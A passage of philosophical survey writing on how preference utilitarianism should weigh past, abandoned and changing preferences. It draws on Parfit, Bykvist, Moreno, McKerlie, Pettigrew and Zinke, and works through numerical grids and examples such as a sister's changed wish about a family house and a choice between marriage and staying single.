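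Bykvist (2007), in *Well-being and Changing Preferences*, makes a similar point about ideals. A bachelor may favour being married only on condition that he would still favour it as a husband, and Bykvist guesses that many people see marriage this way today. But someone who thinks marriage is sacred favours it whether or not he would still favour it later. Likewise, Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he has by then become dishonest and lazy. He regards ideals as characteristically independent of later attitudes, so he expects an appeal to conditional preferences to have only limited success. Unconditional preferences may be a minority, but they include many of the strongest, and the sum weights preferences by strength.

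Our intuitions about abandoned ideals vary from case to case. We may well think that a man who has become dishonest should still be held to his old wish to be honest. But suppose a father once passionately wanted his daughter never to marry outside their faith, but has since lost his faith and now mildly hopes she will marry the man she loves. It would be perverse to obstruct the wedding for his sake because he used to feel more strongly. We seem to be judging the ideals themselves, which a theory that weights preferences only by strength doesn't allow.

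Death raises a separate question, because the dead haven't changed their minds. Parfit held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Since the dead no longer care about anything, it may seem not to matter how events after their deaths affect their desires. In *Past desires and the dead*, Luper (2005) argues that this reasoning rests on a subtle equivocation and doesn't commit Parfit to the conclusion. Luper also has doubts about Parfit's argument for that first claim, about desires we no longer care about.

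Changing one's mind and ceasing to exist are different ways of no longer caring. Rønnow-Rasmussen mentions an alternative form of the condition, in which the person wants something provided that she hasn't acquired a conflicting preference by then. A woman who wants her ashes scattered at sea meets this condition after her death, because she has acquired no new preference, but she doesn't meet the condition that she must still want it. Most people who make wills presumably have the alternative condition in mind, if they have any. They want their heirs to follow the last version of their will, and they would be dismayed to hear that it lapsed just when it was meant to take effect.

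Bostrom gives another reason for taking old preferences seriously. A sleeping man has no active desire to stay alive. Bostrom suggests that even if only active desires count, killing the man might still be wrong because of a desire he had earlier in his life. A theory that ignored the past would need another explanation of why killing him is wrong, such as his latent desires.

### Can past wishes count for less?

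One compromise is to count past preferences at less than full strength. Brandt seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote that in some cases it is plausible not to "ignore past desires altogether". Rønnow-Rasmussen remarks that Brandt never explains what he means by "altogether".

If we discount the sister's old opposition, Tom may sell only if the discount is at least two thirds. Halving her opposition reduces it from 6 to 3, which is still more than 2. It's hard to see what could justify a discount of two thirds, or of any other size.

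Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a reason to doubt the obvious justification for a partial discount, which is that the wish is past. Discussing suffering, he considers the claim that because time passes, past pain matters less than future pain but still matters somewhat. He replies that being past isn't a matter of degree. If the passage of time matters here, it might show that past pain doesn't matter at all, but not that it matters a bit less. The argument carries over to preferences. A discount could instead depend on something that does come in degrees, such as how thoroughly the sister has rejected her old view, but then it would not be justified by the wish being past.

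In a 1989 paper on act-utilitarian prisoner's dilemmas, Rabinowicz suggested a reason for leaving out past preferences completely. If the utilitarian attitude generalises our concern for ourselves, and that concern is directed towards the future, then a utilitarian who identifies with other people will be concerned about their futures as well. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that it's an open question how far we are future-oriented, and unclear what such a psychological fact would imply for a moral theory. Rabinowicz admitted that it is tricky to say why we shouldn't identify with a person in the past.

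Another of Parfit's examples counts against this generalisation. An exile learns that his mother, who is fatally ill, faces months of terrible pain before she dies. The next day he learns that she has already been through this pain and died. Parfit thinks that in the exile's position he might be somewhat less distressed by the second report, but not much. Yet he views his own past suffering with complete indifference, as he believes most people do. The bias towards the future that we have about our own suffering doesn't seem to extend to our concern for other people.

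Parfit adds that he would be less distressed if his mother were still alive, because she would presumably now be indifferent to her past ordeal. If preferences work the same way, the sister's old wish seems unimportant because of what she now thinks of it, not because of its age. A dead person has no later attitude that could make her wishes matter less.

One could also count past preferences only when fulfilling them frustrates no present preference. Tom would then be free to sell, and we could still carry out deathbed wishes that nobody minds. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that this conflicts with a view of intrinsic value associated with the philosopher G. E. Moore. On that view, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature, so if fulfilling the old wish has such value, it has the same value whether or not another wish competes with it. A utilitarian could give up Moore's view,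 but she would then have to explain why competition with a present wish cancels the value of fulfilling a past one, when competition between two present wishes doesn't cancel the value of fulfilling either.

Rønnow-Rasmussen finds one solution most promising: treat the fulfilment of each preference as a different kind of value, and judge each on its merits. This could explain why the convert's old honesty seems to deserve weight and the father's old piety doesn't. But utilitarians need a single kind of value to add up, and nobody has shown how to fit this pluralism into their theory. He concludes that preference utilitarianism has a serious problem.

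### Requiring that the person still wants it

A theory could also take a position between felt fulfilment and unrestricted fulfilment, counting a preference only if the person still holds it when what they wanted happens. Parfit found that some preferences already have this condition built in, and such a theory would apply it to all of them.

Bruckner's *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* describes a theory of well-being of this kind. If I want fame today and become famous tomorrow, I benefit only if I still want fame tomorrow. Such a rule would count the father's wish for his daughters' happiness for as long as he has it, even if he never hears how they are, but not the opposition that Tom's sister has given up. It also seems to escape the Moorean objection, since the valuable state can consist of wanting something and having it at the same time. Competing wishes, whether the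 same person's or someone else's, make no difference to that state.

The rule isn't biased against the past either, because it would equally exclude a wish that someone will have next year about what happens today. In a 2003 paper, Bykvist similarly set out to show that preference utilitarians can avoid the problem of past desires without excluding past preferences just because they are past. Brandt had suggested that this problem makes any morally relevant concept of desire-satisfaction unintelligible. Avoiding bias against the past is important for across-time weighting, whose main attraction is that it treats all times alike.

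But the rule excludes every wish about what happens after one's death, and it would let a man who has become dishonest disregard his old ideal. Bruckner rejects the theory he describes and argues that satisfying past desires affects well-being even when the person no longer has them. The speaker in *Past Desires and Well-being*, a University of Oxford conference talk, disagrees, arguing that anyone who thinks well-being consists in fulfilled desires must deny that fulfilling an abandoned desire about the present contributes to it, even if the desire wasn't conditional on the person continuing to have it.

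Hare's theory comes close to the same rule, since he gave priority to now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. In 1989, the journal *Theoria* published Rabinowicz's response to Hare's treatment of prudence, "Hare on Prudence", and Hare's reply, "Prudence and Past Preferences". Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks Hare's reply seems to overlook the drawbacks of restricting value to felt fulfilment.

Hare's argument for utilitarianism also makes past preferences hard to dismiss. It relies on the principle, as Rabinowicz states it, that if I fully know what I would prefer in some hypothetical situation, I must now have an equally strong preference about what should happen in that situation. So when I imagine waiting for a professor in John's or Mary's place, I am supposed to take on their preferences. Tom can also imagine being his sister years ago, when she wanted the house to stay in the family. It isn't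 obvious why he should take on the preferences of people who exist now but not the one she had then. Rabinowicz thinks the principle needs qualifying, because knowing that I would want to cause pain if I were a sadist doesn't make me endorse causing pain in that case. But his qualification concerns preferences that seem corrupt or irrational, and wanting to keep a childhood home wasn't corrupt.

### Abandoned wishes under a fixed date

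Under single-time weighting, an abandoned wish counts only if the person gave it up after the fixed date. Suppose Tom's sister opposed selling the house until March, when she changed her mind. If the date is in June, only her wish to sell counts, and Tom should sell. If the date is in January, only her opposition counts, and he should keep the house, however long and strongly she goes on wanting it sold. Across-time weighting at least adds her new wish to the sum, where it could eventually outweigh the old one.

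The choice of date matters even more for the dying author's book. Suppose he dies before he can act on his change of mind, and an executor who uses single-time weighting finds the manuscript. The author's preferences on his last day favour leaving it in the drawer, but a week earlier they favoured publication with the strength of a lifelong passion. The value of posthumous fame did not change in that week, and the theory gives the executor no reason to prefer one date to the other.

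In the choice between two worlds, if preferences are weighed at the moment of choice, the wishes of the dead don't count, because the dead have no preferences then. The living win, however strong those wishes were. If preferences are weighed at a date before the deaths, the wishes of the dead count in full, but those of anyone born since that date don't count. The empty world could then win even where across-time weighting would favour the living.

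Using a fixed date is less rigid when some preferences are conditional on lasting. If in January the sister wanted Tom to keep the house for as long as she went on wanting it, that conditional preference is the one to count. After March it gives Tom no reason to keep the house. It gives him no reason to sell either, because her wish for a sale came after the fixed date, unless in January she also wanted him to follow her later wishes. Her unconditional wishes and ideals from January still count at full strength.

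Moving-date weighting handles changed minds more easily, because Tom would consider only what his sister wants at the time he decides. It handles the wishes of the dead badly. If a dying man wants his letters burned, his wish has full weight while he is alive, and an agent at his bedside may sincerely plan to burn them. After the funeral, the agent faces a new decision and weighs preferences again, this time without the man's. If his family is even slightly curious about the letters and nobody alive wants them burned, then on this view the agent should let the family read them. A man who foresaw this would want the agent to weigh preferences as of a fixed date before his death.

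## How should a life be scored when its preferences change?

Tom's sister changed her mind about a house, but people also change their minds about whole periods of their lives. Thomas Nagel gives an example in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). When you are young, you prefer your adventurous life to the quiet old age you expect, but once you are old, you prefer the quiet life. A utilitarian needs to know which period is better for you, or at least how to score your life as a whole, before she can add your life to other people's.

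One could say that youth is better judged from youth, and old age is better judged from old age. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, rejects this because it leaves no stable answer to whether your life is improving. He represents such cases as grids. Each row gives a person's attitudes at one time, and each column stands for the period those attitudes are about. A positive number means that she favours the period, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, fills in Nagel's example with these numbers:

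| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | 7 |

The "selves" are just the same person at different times, and the two periods have the same length.

The strengths used so far only compared one thing with another, but the numbers in this grid also record whether she favours a thing at all. Bykvist uses a headache to explain the difference in his earlier paper on changing preferences. He prefers not having one to having one, but he feels neutral about not having a headache and negative about having one.

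Bykvist distinguishes three theories that score a period differently. The attitude theory places value in the satisfied attitude, which exists when the person holds it, so it adds up the period's row. The object theory places value in the thing favoured, so it adds up the period's column. The satisfaction theory places value in the combination of the two. In Bykvist's version, this combination counts towards a period only if both the attitude and its object fall within that period, so only the diagonal cell counts.

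| | Youth | Old age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude theory (rows) | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 | 9 |
| Object theory (columns) | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 | 9 |
| Satisfaction theory (diagonal) | 10 | 7 | 17 |

All three theories rank youth above old age here, but they differ on how much better youth was, and the diagonal theory also gives a different total.

Single-time weighting uses one row of the grid. If the date falls in youth, the two periods get 10 and −5, and if it falls in old age, they get −3 and 7. Across-time weighting uses both rows, but we have to decide whether to add up all four cells or only the diagonal. The formula for *A*(*w*) includes all four, because it counts every preference someone holds, whatever time the preference is about. The diagonal includes only now-for-now and later-for-later preferences, the ones Hare favoured.

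This decision can change what someone ought to do. Suppose the young adventurer can sign a contract committing her to more expeditions in old age. Suppose also that each self gives a way of living the same score at whatever age it happens, so the young self gives an adventurous old age 10 and the old self gives it −3.

| | Quiet old age | Adventurous old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self's row | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
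| Old self's row | −3 + 7 = 4 | −3 − 3 = −6 |
| All four cells | 9 | 14 |
| Diagonal only | 10 + 7 = 17 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

Single-time weighting favours the contract if the chosen date is in youth. So does across-time weighting if it adds up all the cells, because the young self's enthusiasm for adventure is stronger than the old self's dislike of it. Counting only the diagonal favours a quiet old age, because the old woman is the one who would have to go on the expeditions.

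### The case for the diagonal

Bykvist uses "diagonalism" for the rule that a period is good for you if and only if you favour it at the time. He treats it as a constraint on theories of well-being, not a complete theory. The rule gives the same answer whatever date we assess the life from, because the diagonal cells record only whether you favour each period during that period.

It also respects the common idea that what is good for a person must in some way engage her, which Bykvist calls the resonance constraint. It would be odd to say that a part of your life resonates with you if you feel nothing for it while you are living it. For example, an old man who hates the expedition he is on gains little from the fact that he would once have loved it.

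Another advantage of using the diagonal is that we can compare periods that the person herself never could. A child may be too young to grasp what her adult life will be like, and as an adult she may no longer remember her childhood. The cells off the diagonal are then blank, but we can still compare how much the child favoured her childhood with how much the adult favours her adult life.

The diagonal sometimes conflicts with a person's own comparisons. Suppose someone early in life gives that period −2 and her expected later life −4. Later, she gives the early period 4 and the later one 2. She prefers the early period at both times, but the diagonal ranks the later one higher, scoring the early period −2 and the later one 2. Bykvist thinks this ranking is right, because she hated the early period while she was in it and likes the later one.

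His two main counterexamples concern lives that improve. In the first grid below, someone dislikes her early life and looks forward to a better one. When it comes, she likes it but now hates her past. In the second grid, she dislikes her early life and dreads her later life, but ends up liking both.

| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| **Hoping, then looking back in dismay** | | |
| Early self | −2 | 2 |
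| Later self | −4 | 4 |
| **Dreading, then looking back fondly** | | |
| Early self | −2 | −4 |
| Later self | 2 | 4 |

In the hopeful case, each row adds up to zero, so her life does not improve according to the attitude theory. In the fearful case, each column adds up to zero, so it does not improve according to the object theory. Yet in both cases she goes from disliking the life she is living to liking it, as the diagonal rises from −2 to 4.

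These examples depend on the assumption that favouring something to some degree exactly cancels disfavouring something to the same degree. Bykvist also gives an argument that doesn't require it. He says that how well off you are at a time should depend only on that time, whereas both rival theories make it depend on events or attitudes at other times. He puts less weight on this argument because it seems to imply that memories or knowledge of the past can't improve your life now.

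Attitudes that come and go quickly raise a different problem for the diagonal. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, considers the objection that desire theories misjudge how well-being depends on fleeting desires, long-standing desires and changes in a desire's strength. The objection applies to "simple concurrentism", which, like the diagonal, is based on what someone wants at the time. For example, a mountaineer who has loved climbing for thirty years may hate every minute of one wet afternoon. We can count that afternoon as bad for her, or we can say that her lasting love of climbing made it worthwhile. Bykvist avoids this choice in his grids by assuming that attitudes don't change within a period. We have to make it if we weight preferences across time, because we then sum over moments of experience.

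### Wishes about the whole life

Bykvist scores periods by the diagonal, but he doesn't want to score lives by adding up the diagonal alone, because people also care about the order of events. He would rather have a relationship that starts poorly and ends well than one that starts well and ends poorly, and no moment-by-moment attitude captures that preference.

Bykvist gives three cases in which attitudes towards other times seem to matter. A child grows up in adversity and wishes for a fulfilling future, which she later gets. An author finishes a great work and wants it published, but falls into a coma just before it is. An artist who was too depressed to value her achievements looks back on them with appreciation in old age. Bykvist doesn't think the child's later life made her better off during her childhood, since her life wasn't fulfilling yet. But he thinks getting the life she always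 wanted should count for something in her life as a whole.

He therefore treats the fulfilment of such wishes as a good that belongs to the whole life and to no particular period. How much this good weighs remains open, but he suggests that it may depend on how long the person had the attitude, how she came to have it, how closely she is connected psychologically to the person she was or will be at the other time, and how valuable the thing she wanted is.

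A utilitarian who sums over whole lives has to choose this weight. In the contract example, the diagonal cells add up to 17 for a quiet old age and 7 for an adventurous one. The other cells add up to −8 and 7, respectively. If we give those cells a weight *k*, from 0 to 1, the totals are 17 − 8*k* and 7 + 7*k*, which are equal when *k* is two thirds. She should have a quiet old age if *k* is lower and sign the contract if it is higher. So someone who accepts everything Bykvist says about how well off people are at particular times might still conclude that she should sign.

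### Better for you, or better off?

Moreno thinks the question about Nagel's example combines two questions. The first is how well off you are during a period, meaning how well the world satisfies the attitudes you have then. The attitude theory measures this by adding up the row. The second is how good the period is for you, given all the attitudes you ever have towards it. The object theory measures this by adding up the column.

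To separate the two, she replaces the periods with objects. You get a watch and a ring when you are young and keep both all your life. Your young self gives the watch 10 and the ring −5, and your old self gives them −3 and 7. How well the two possessions suit you while you are young is 10 − 5 = 5, and how good the ring is for you over your whole life is −5 + 7 = 2. Both totals make sense, but the diagonal measures neither. In Nagel's example the two are easy to confuse because a period is both the time when you have an attitude and the thing the attitude is about.

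Moreno can therefore find some improvement in each of Bykvist's counterexamples. In the hopeful case, the person is equally well off at both times, but the columns add up to −6 and 6, so the later period is better for her. In the fearful case, the two periods are equally good for her, but the rows add up to −6 and 6, so she is better off later.

Many people will still feel that the hopeful person ends up better off. Moreno suggests that this is because we often misread attitudes about other times. Suppose you love grapes now but will dislike them when you are old. If you give "having grapes in old age" a high score, you probably mean only that you would enjoy grapes if you had them now. You don't care whether your older self eats them. Moreno calls such an attitude counterfactual, and it doesn't affect how well satisfied you are. If all the off-diagonal attitudes are counterfactual, only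 the diagonal matters, which would explain its appeal. But if your young self does object to your owning a ring in old age, she sees no reason to ignore that objection when we ask how well off you were when young.

The distinction helps with the contract example. If the young adventurer means only that she would hate sitting at home *now*, neither her −5 for a quiet old age nor her 10 for an adventurous one belongs in the grid. The same goes for the old self's dislike of her youth. That leaves only the diagonal, 17 against 7, and the two versions of across-time weighting no longer conflict. They still conflict if she has an ideal of living boldly to the end, the kind of preference that also made abandoned wishes a difficult case.

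Moreno's defence of the attitude theory is less convincing when she describes how the selves in the hopeful case would explain their scores. The young self says that "the knowledge and hope" of a better future made her life worth living, and the old self says that knowing about her past struggles made hers less valuable. But the hope and the painful knowledge are experiences each self has at the time, so Bykvist can count them on the diagonal if that self has attitudes towards them. A better test is a child who wishes for a fulfilling future, expects never to have one, and gets it twenty years later. On the attitude theory, the future success makes her better off as a child, even though it changes nothing in her childhood. Bykvist's view that the success counts towards her life but not her childhood seems more plausible.

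Moreno answers the worry that having two concepts is needlessly complicated by giving a use for each. If you want to comfort someone when she is worst off, Moreno thinks you should compare rows to find the period in which her attitudes are least satisfied. If you are choosing between creating a person with a certain life and creating her with the same life plus one more period, Moreno thinks you should look at the column for the added period.

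The second example works only if the new self has no attitudes about earlier times. In Nagel's example, a life that ended with youth would score 10. Adding old age lowers the score to 9, the total of all four cells, even though the column for old age adds up to 2, because the old self rates her youth at −3. This result is also awkward for anyone who adds up all the cells, since the old woman favours her quiet life at strength 7, yet on this sum her life would have gone better without it, unless we add a wish to go on living. If we count only the diagonal cells, old age adds 7.

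The two ways of scoring periods always give the same total for a life, here 9, because they add up the same cells in a different order. Moreno's distinction therefore matters less to a utilitarian than to someone who wants to compare periods. The utilitarian sum does depend on whether wishes about other times count in full, as they do in Moreno's total, or at some lower weight.

### When the choice changes the preferences

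In Nagel's example, you grow old whatever you do, but sometimes a person's choice determines what she will want. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone thinking about marriage who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. Bykvist (2007) explains that marriage would give him perfectionist ideas that his own marriage couldn't live up to, while as a bachelor he would have less exacting standards. In the following grid, which fits this description, the rows now stand for the two lives he might lead, and each number is his attitude towards a whole life.

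| | Being married | Being single |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes if he marries | −2 | 0 |
| Attitudes if he stays single | 8 | 6 |

Single-time weighting uses his preference on the day he decides, rather than either row. If he slightly prefers marriage that day, it implies that he should marry, even though he would be miserable. Moving-date weighting would do no better. Once married, he would prefer to be single, so he should divorce if he can. If his attitudes changed again after the divorce, he should remarry.

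Across-time weighting uses only the row that his choice makes actual, because the existing-preferences restriction excludes attitudes he will never have. But the result depends on what we mean by strength. If it is only how much he prefers one life to the other, the choices tie, because each leaves him with an unfulfilled preference of strength 2 for the other life. A tie is hard to believe, because he would dislike his married life and like his single one. To break it, the theory must count how much he favours the life he leads, which is −2 if he marries and 6 if he doesn't.

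Bykvist argues that appealing to both kinds of attitude can lead to a contradiction. His grid for this differs from the last one in only its top row:

| | Being married | Being single |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes if he marries | 0 | −2 |
| Attitudes if he stays single | 8 | 6 |

He now prefers marriage whichever life he leads. (The paper doesn't name the two lives in this grid; marriage is an example added here.) The contradiction comes from two principles. World-Bound Well-Being holds that a life is good for someone if and only if he would favour it if he led it. Dominance holds that one life is better for someone than another if he would prefer it whichever of the two he led.

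By World-Bound Well-Being, married life isn't good for him, because he would be neutral about it, while single life is, because he would favour it. A life that isn't good for him can't be better for him than one that is, so married life isn't better for him. But he prefers married life in both rows, 0 to −2 and 8 to 6, so Dominance implies that it is better for him, which is a contradiction.

The argument depends only on the order of the numbers within each row and on whether he favours the life he is leading, so we don't need to compare strengths between the rows. A preference utilitarian therefore can't rebut the argument by denying that a husband's preferences share a scale with a bachelor's.

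### Ways out of the contradiction

If a life is good or better only relative to the attitudes of one possible future self, the contradiction disappears, but the person choosing gets no advice. He wants to know which life would be better for him, not just which would be better according to each future self's attitudes. Using fully informed preferences helps only if his two possible selves would then agree, and Bykvist sees no reason why they must.

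Another suggestion is to score a life by the attitudes the person actually ends up with. If he will come to prefer whichever career he chooses, then each career is best if he chooses it. Bykvist's example is a choice between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing the folk fiddle in Sweden. The person has to know which job he will take before he can work out which is better for him, and by then he has nothing left to deliberate about.

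A comparativist keeps Dominance and gives up World-Bound Well-Being, so that only preferences between lives matter. Bykvist objects with the case of someone who would detest both lives at −20 if he led one of them, and favour both at 20 if he led the other. He has no preference between the two lives whichever one he leads, but it would be absurd to call them equally good for him. Adding up the scores for each life also makes them equal, since each gets −20 from one set of preferences and 20 from the other.

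Dominance can also form a cycle. Suppose Paul could become a painter, a banker or a teacher. As a painter, he would rank teaching first, painting second and banking last. As a banker, he would rank painting first, banking second and teaching last. As a teacher, he would rank banking first, teaching second and painting last. The painter and the banker both prefer painting to banking, so painting is better than banking. Likewise, banking is better than teaching because the banker and the teacher both prefer it, and teaching is better than painting because the teacher and the painter both prefer it. Each career is therefore worse than another, even though each possible Paul has a consistent ranking.

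Bykvist's own solution is to reject Dominance and compare the diagonal cells, which show how the man would feel about being married if he were married and about being single if he were single. In the contradictory grid these values are 0 and 6, so he should stay single. How he would have felt about a life he never leads is irrelevant. For a preference utilitarian, strength then can't be just a matter of preferring one thing to another. Bykvist shows how she might still define it using preferences. Someone favours a thing if he prefers it to something he is indifferent towards, and the size of that preference gives the strength. Comparing the two values still requires a scale that covers both of the man's possible selves.

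### McKerlie on frustrated comparisons

In *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’* (2007), the philosopher Dennis McKerlie accepts Bykvist's solution in its broadest form: when a choice will create one of two future selves with conflicting preferences, prudence favours creating the one with more well-being. But he questions how Bykvist measures well-being. He considers a case in which the married self would hate his life, and the single self would love his own but would love marriage even more. Bykvist thinks it obvious that the man should stay single. McKerlie suspects that this judgement may rest on a belief that comparative preferences have no weight against "one-place desires", which are desires for a life that don't compare it with another.

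One way to give comparisons some weight is to subtract something for regret. Bykvist's 2007 paper considers this, along with McKerlie's example of a man who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets that he never managed to write a book expressing his best ideas. A simple version scores a life by how much the person favours it, minus how much more he favours the best alternative. In the first marriage grid, the married man gets −2 − 2 = −4 and the single man gets 6 − 2 = 4, so he should still stay single.

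In other cases the deduction changes the result, sometimes for the worse. Suppose someone would be neutral about his life in one job and favour his life in a second job with strength 20, and would prefer the second job whichever he had. Suppose also that there is a third life he would favour with strength 100 if he had the second job, but be neutral about if he had the first. Regret reduces the second job's score to 20 − 80 = −60 and the first job's to 0 − 20 = −20. The first job therefore scores higher, even if nobody could offer him the third life.

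Bykvist's main reply is that subtracting the regret would count it twice, because the numbers already reflect it. They measure a man's attitude towards his whole life, including the experience of having that career while regretting the unwritten book.

That deals with felt regret, but an unfulfilled preference need not cause any. Bykvist asks how the absence of a life someone ranks higher could make things worse for him if he has no unwanted feelings about it, and says that "the absence of a good does not make a bad". A preference utilitarian can't use the first part of this reply as it stands, because she counts the fulfilment of preferences whether or not anyone feels it. She needs another reason to ignore the bachelor's wish to be married. She could say that the wish is already part of his attitude towards his life as a whole. Or she could give it some weight and accept that a man who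 likes his life may still be a little worse off for wanting another. In the first marriage grid, a modest deduction wouldn't change the result. In *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's ‘Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time’* (2007), Bykvist concedes some of the difficulties McKerlie raises for his theory.

### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Bykvist gives each possible self a say about the life it leads. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* gives past, present and future selves a say about the same choice, but not an equal one. If *u*(*k*, *w*) is how good an outcome *w* is according to self *k*, and *a*(*k*) is that self's weight, the person should choose by

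*P*(*w*) = Σ *a*(*k*) × *u*(*k*, *w*)

The weights add up to 1. When the outcome is uncertain, she maximises the expected value of this sum. Giving all the weight to one self would produce single-time weighting for one person. Giving equal weights to periods of equal length would bring the result closer to across-time weighting, although an average doesn't grow as more periods are added.

Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, illustrate the proposal with a woman called Anne. She and her partner used to dream of having a family. She would now rather travel, but she expects that if she had a baby, she would prefer to have settled down. Their example gives these numbers:

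| | Weight | Settling down | Travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past Anne | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Present Anne | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Future Anne | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Anne should keep travelling, though two of her three selves disagree. Strohmaier and Messerli then add a second possible future Anne, who would give settling down a 5. If the two future selves split the weight of 0.3 equally, the sum for settling down rises to 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.85, and she should have the child.

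The totals depend on which future self's preferences are used. Future Anne gives travelling a 1 as a mother, but if Anne keeps travelling, she may never become a mother. A theory that counts only existing preferences should therefore use the score that the future traveller would give. If she would still give travelling a 2, its sum rises to 0.1 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.9, and travelling has the higher total even in the case of the more enthusiastic mother. The same problem arises in the marriage grid, where each choice also determines which future self evaluates it.

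### What fixes the weights?

According to Strohmaier and Messerli, Pettigrew thinks rationality places few strict limits on the weights. He looks for considerations that make some weights more reasonable than others, and connects them to Parfit's work on personal identity. One consideration is what past selves have sacrificed. If Anne worked hard and saved for years to have a child, she owes it to her earlier self to give that self's preferences some weight now.

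A self's weight can also depend on how much it shares with the present self. Memories, beliefs and experiences connect Anne more closely to herself next year than to herself in forty years, so the more distant self may get less weight. Shared values matter too. Suppose a student doesn't care about money and despises people who do, but studies business because he expects to become one of them. Pettigrew thinks the student will feel alienated from his own choice. Giving more weight to selves whose values are close to his present ones reduces this alienation.

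For Paul, who is choosing between art school and business school, that last consideration limits the influence of the contented banker he might become. It also brings the proposal closer to single-time weighting, because it gives the most weight to the selves that agree with his present self. But a future self who disagrees with him may be the one who most needs a say. For example, the old woman on her expedition has to live with the contract she signed as a young adventurer, though she shares few of the values she had then.

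Bykvist, who reviewed the book for *Mind* in 2021, allows psychological connection a similar role in his own later paper. There it helps determine how much someone's wishes about other times count towards her whole life. Unlike in Pettigrew's sum, it doesn't reduce the weight of what she feels about the period she is living through.

### Criticisms of the weighted sum

Yoaav Isaacs (2020) denies that changing preferences call for a new theory. As Strohmaier and Messerli report his view, an agent should simply maximise expected utility by her current beliefs and utilities. If Anne now wants the opposite of what she will want later, she should even prevent her future self from getting what she will want then. A defender of this view can add that present preferences often already take future ones into account. If Anne already wants her future self to be content, giving that self a separate weight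 counts the same wish twice.

Strohmaier and Messerli answer that people don't always care about their future selves in this way. They imagine Luke, who values his working life and resents that he will one day prefer to retire and go fishing. He might save less money to make sure that he can't. If only his present preferences count, nothing weighs against this plan. Across-time weighting would count his later wish to fish, and so would Pettigrew's sum if it gives his retired self any weight.

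It can also be hard to know what a future self will want. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know what being a parent will be like for them until they become one. Pettigrew proposes treating the future utility as uncertain and estimating it with evidence from other people. If 40 per cent of comparable parents value having children at 2 and 60 per cent at 4, the expected utility is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Isaacs objects that we can't average different people's utilities unless they share a scale. Not knowing future preferences is also a problem for anyone who uses the diagonal to make a choice. Bykvist can compare a childhood with an adulthood that the child couldn't imagine, but the child can't use the comparison to plan.

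Some evidence suggests that major changes aren't especially hard to predict. Strohmaier and Messerli report that Mathony and Messerli compared how well people forecast their happiness after transformative experiences and after ordinary ones, and found no systematic difference in accuracy. This helps only if predicting happiness is a good stand-in for predicting how strongly one will favour a life, which a preference utilitarian has reason to question.

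Past selves raise a further problem because memory is unreliable. Anne may remember that she once wanted children without remembering how much. Strohmaier and Messerli consider replacing her past utility with an average over the past selves that fit her evidence, as Pettigrew does for future selves. But Pettigrew gives weight to the past partly because past selves made real sacrifices, and Anne owes nothing for sacrifices she might have made but didn't.

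They also doubt whether the considerations about weights are precise enough to settle a choice. In Anne's original table, travelling scores higher only because her present self has more than half the weight. At 0.5 the two options tie, and at 0.4 she should settle down. The appeal to sacrifice, memory and shared values does not determine whether the right weight is 0.4 or 0.6. And if moral obligations to her past self help determine the weight, someone who doubts that there are such obligations may be unable to work out what is rational for her to do.

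A preference utilitarian who used these weights would face a problem that Anne doesn't. Pettigrew averages within one life, so a person's weights add up to 1 however long she lives. If each person's average entered the utilitarian sum once, someone who wanted something for eighty years would count no more than someone who lived for one year and wanted it just as strongly. Bostrom's sum over moments would give the longer life eighty times the weight. To get the same result from Pettigrew's averages, we would have to multiply each by the length of the life. That length may depend on what we choose, and so may the number of selves whose preferences count.

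## Can people be satisfied by changing what they want?

Tom's sister changed her mind without anyone's help, and Paul's preferences would change as a by-product of his training. People can also change preferences on purpose, because replacing a wish may be easier than fulfilling it. If Ann wants an apple and we only have a banana, we could find an apple or get her to want the banana. Zinke points out that neither method is better under the basic formula of preference utilitarianism, since only the total amount of fulfilment matters. In her grimmer example, Ben is starving, and we could either give him food or try to persuade him that he would rather be dead.

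### When changing the preference seems right

Preference utilitarians usually assume that we should change the world and leave people's wants alone. Zinke thinks we should sometimes change the wants instead, and gives two cases. In the first, your teenage daughter Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that singing lessons won't fix. You can't fulfil her wish, so you should try to change it, perhaps by encouraging her interest in painting or sport. In the second, Ann has grown up and is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants mountains, he wants the sea, they can afford only one trip, and they are determined to go together. Both can get what they want only if one of them comes to prefer the other's choice.

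Changing the preference seems right in both cases, but the methods are gentle, and in the second case the couple have asked for help. If Ann's parents made her indifferent to music by putting a drug in her breakfast, the sum of fulfilled preferences might be the same, but far fewer people would approve.

The two ways of weighting also explain the pop star case differently. If the parents use single-time weighting and fix the date today, Ann's wish to be a star stays in the sum at full strength, and enjoying painting later doesn't fulfil it. They have a reason to steer her towards painting only if somebody today wants her to have ambitions she can achieve. That is likely, since they want this themselves and Ann probably doesn't want a lifetime of disappointment. Across-time weighting gives them a more direct reason, because it counts her love of painting for as long as she has it.

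### The preference adjustment machine

Zinke then imagines an extreme case of this method, a machine that deletes all of a person's unfulfilled preferences and gives her a maximally strong preference for everything that is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, she wants it to be even. If everyone were plugged in, the preferences of existing people would be fulfilled as much as possible, though nothing outside their heads would have improved. The formula implies that we ought to plug everyone in, including ourselves. Zinke finds this counterintuitive but does not object to readers who accept it.

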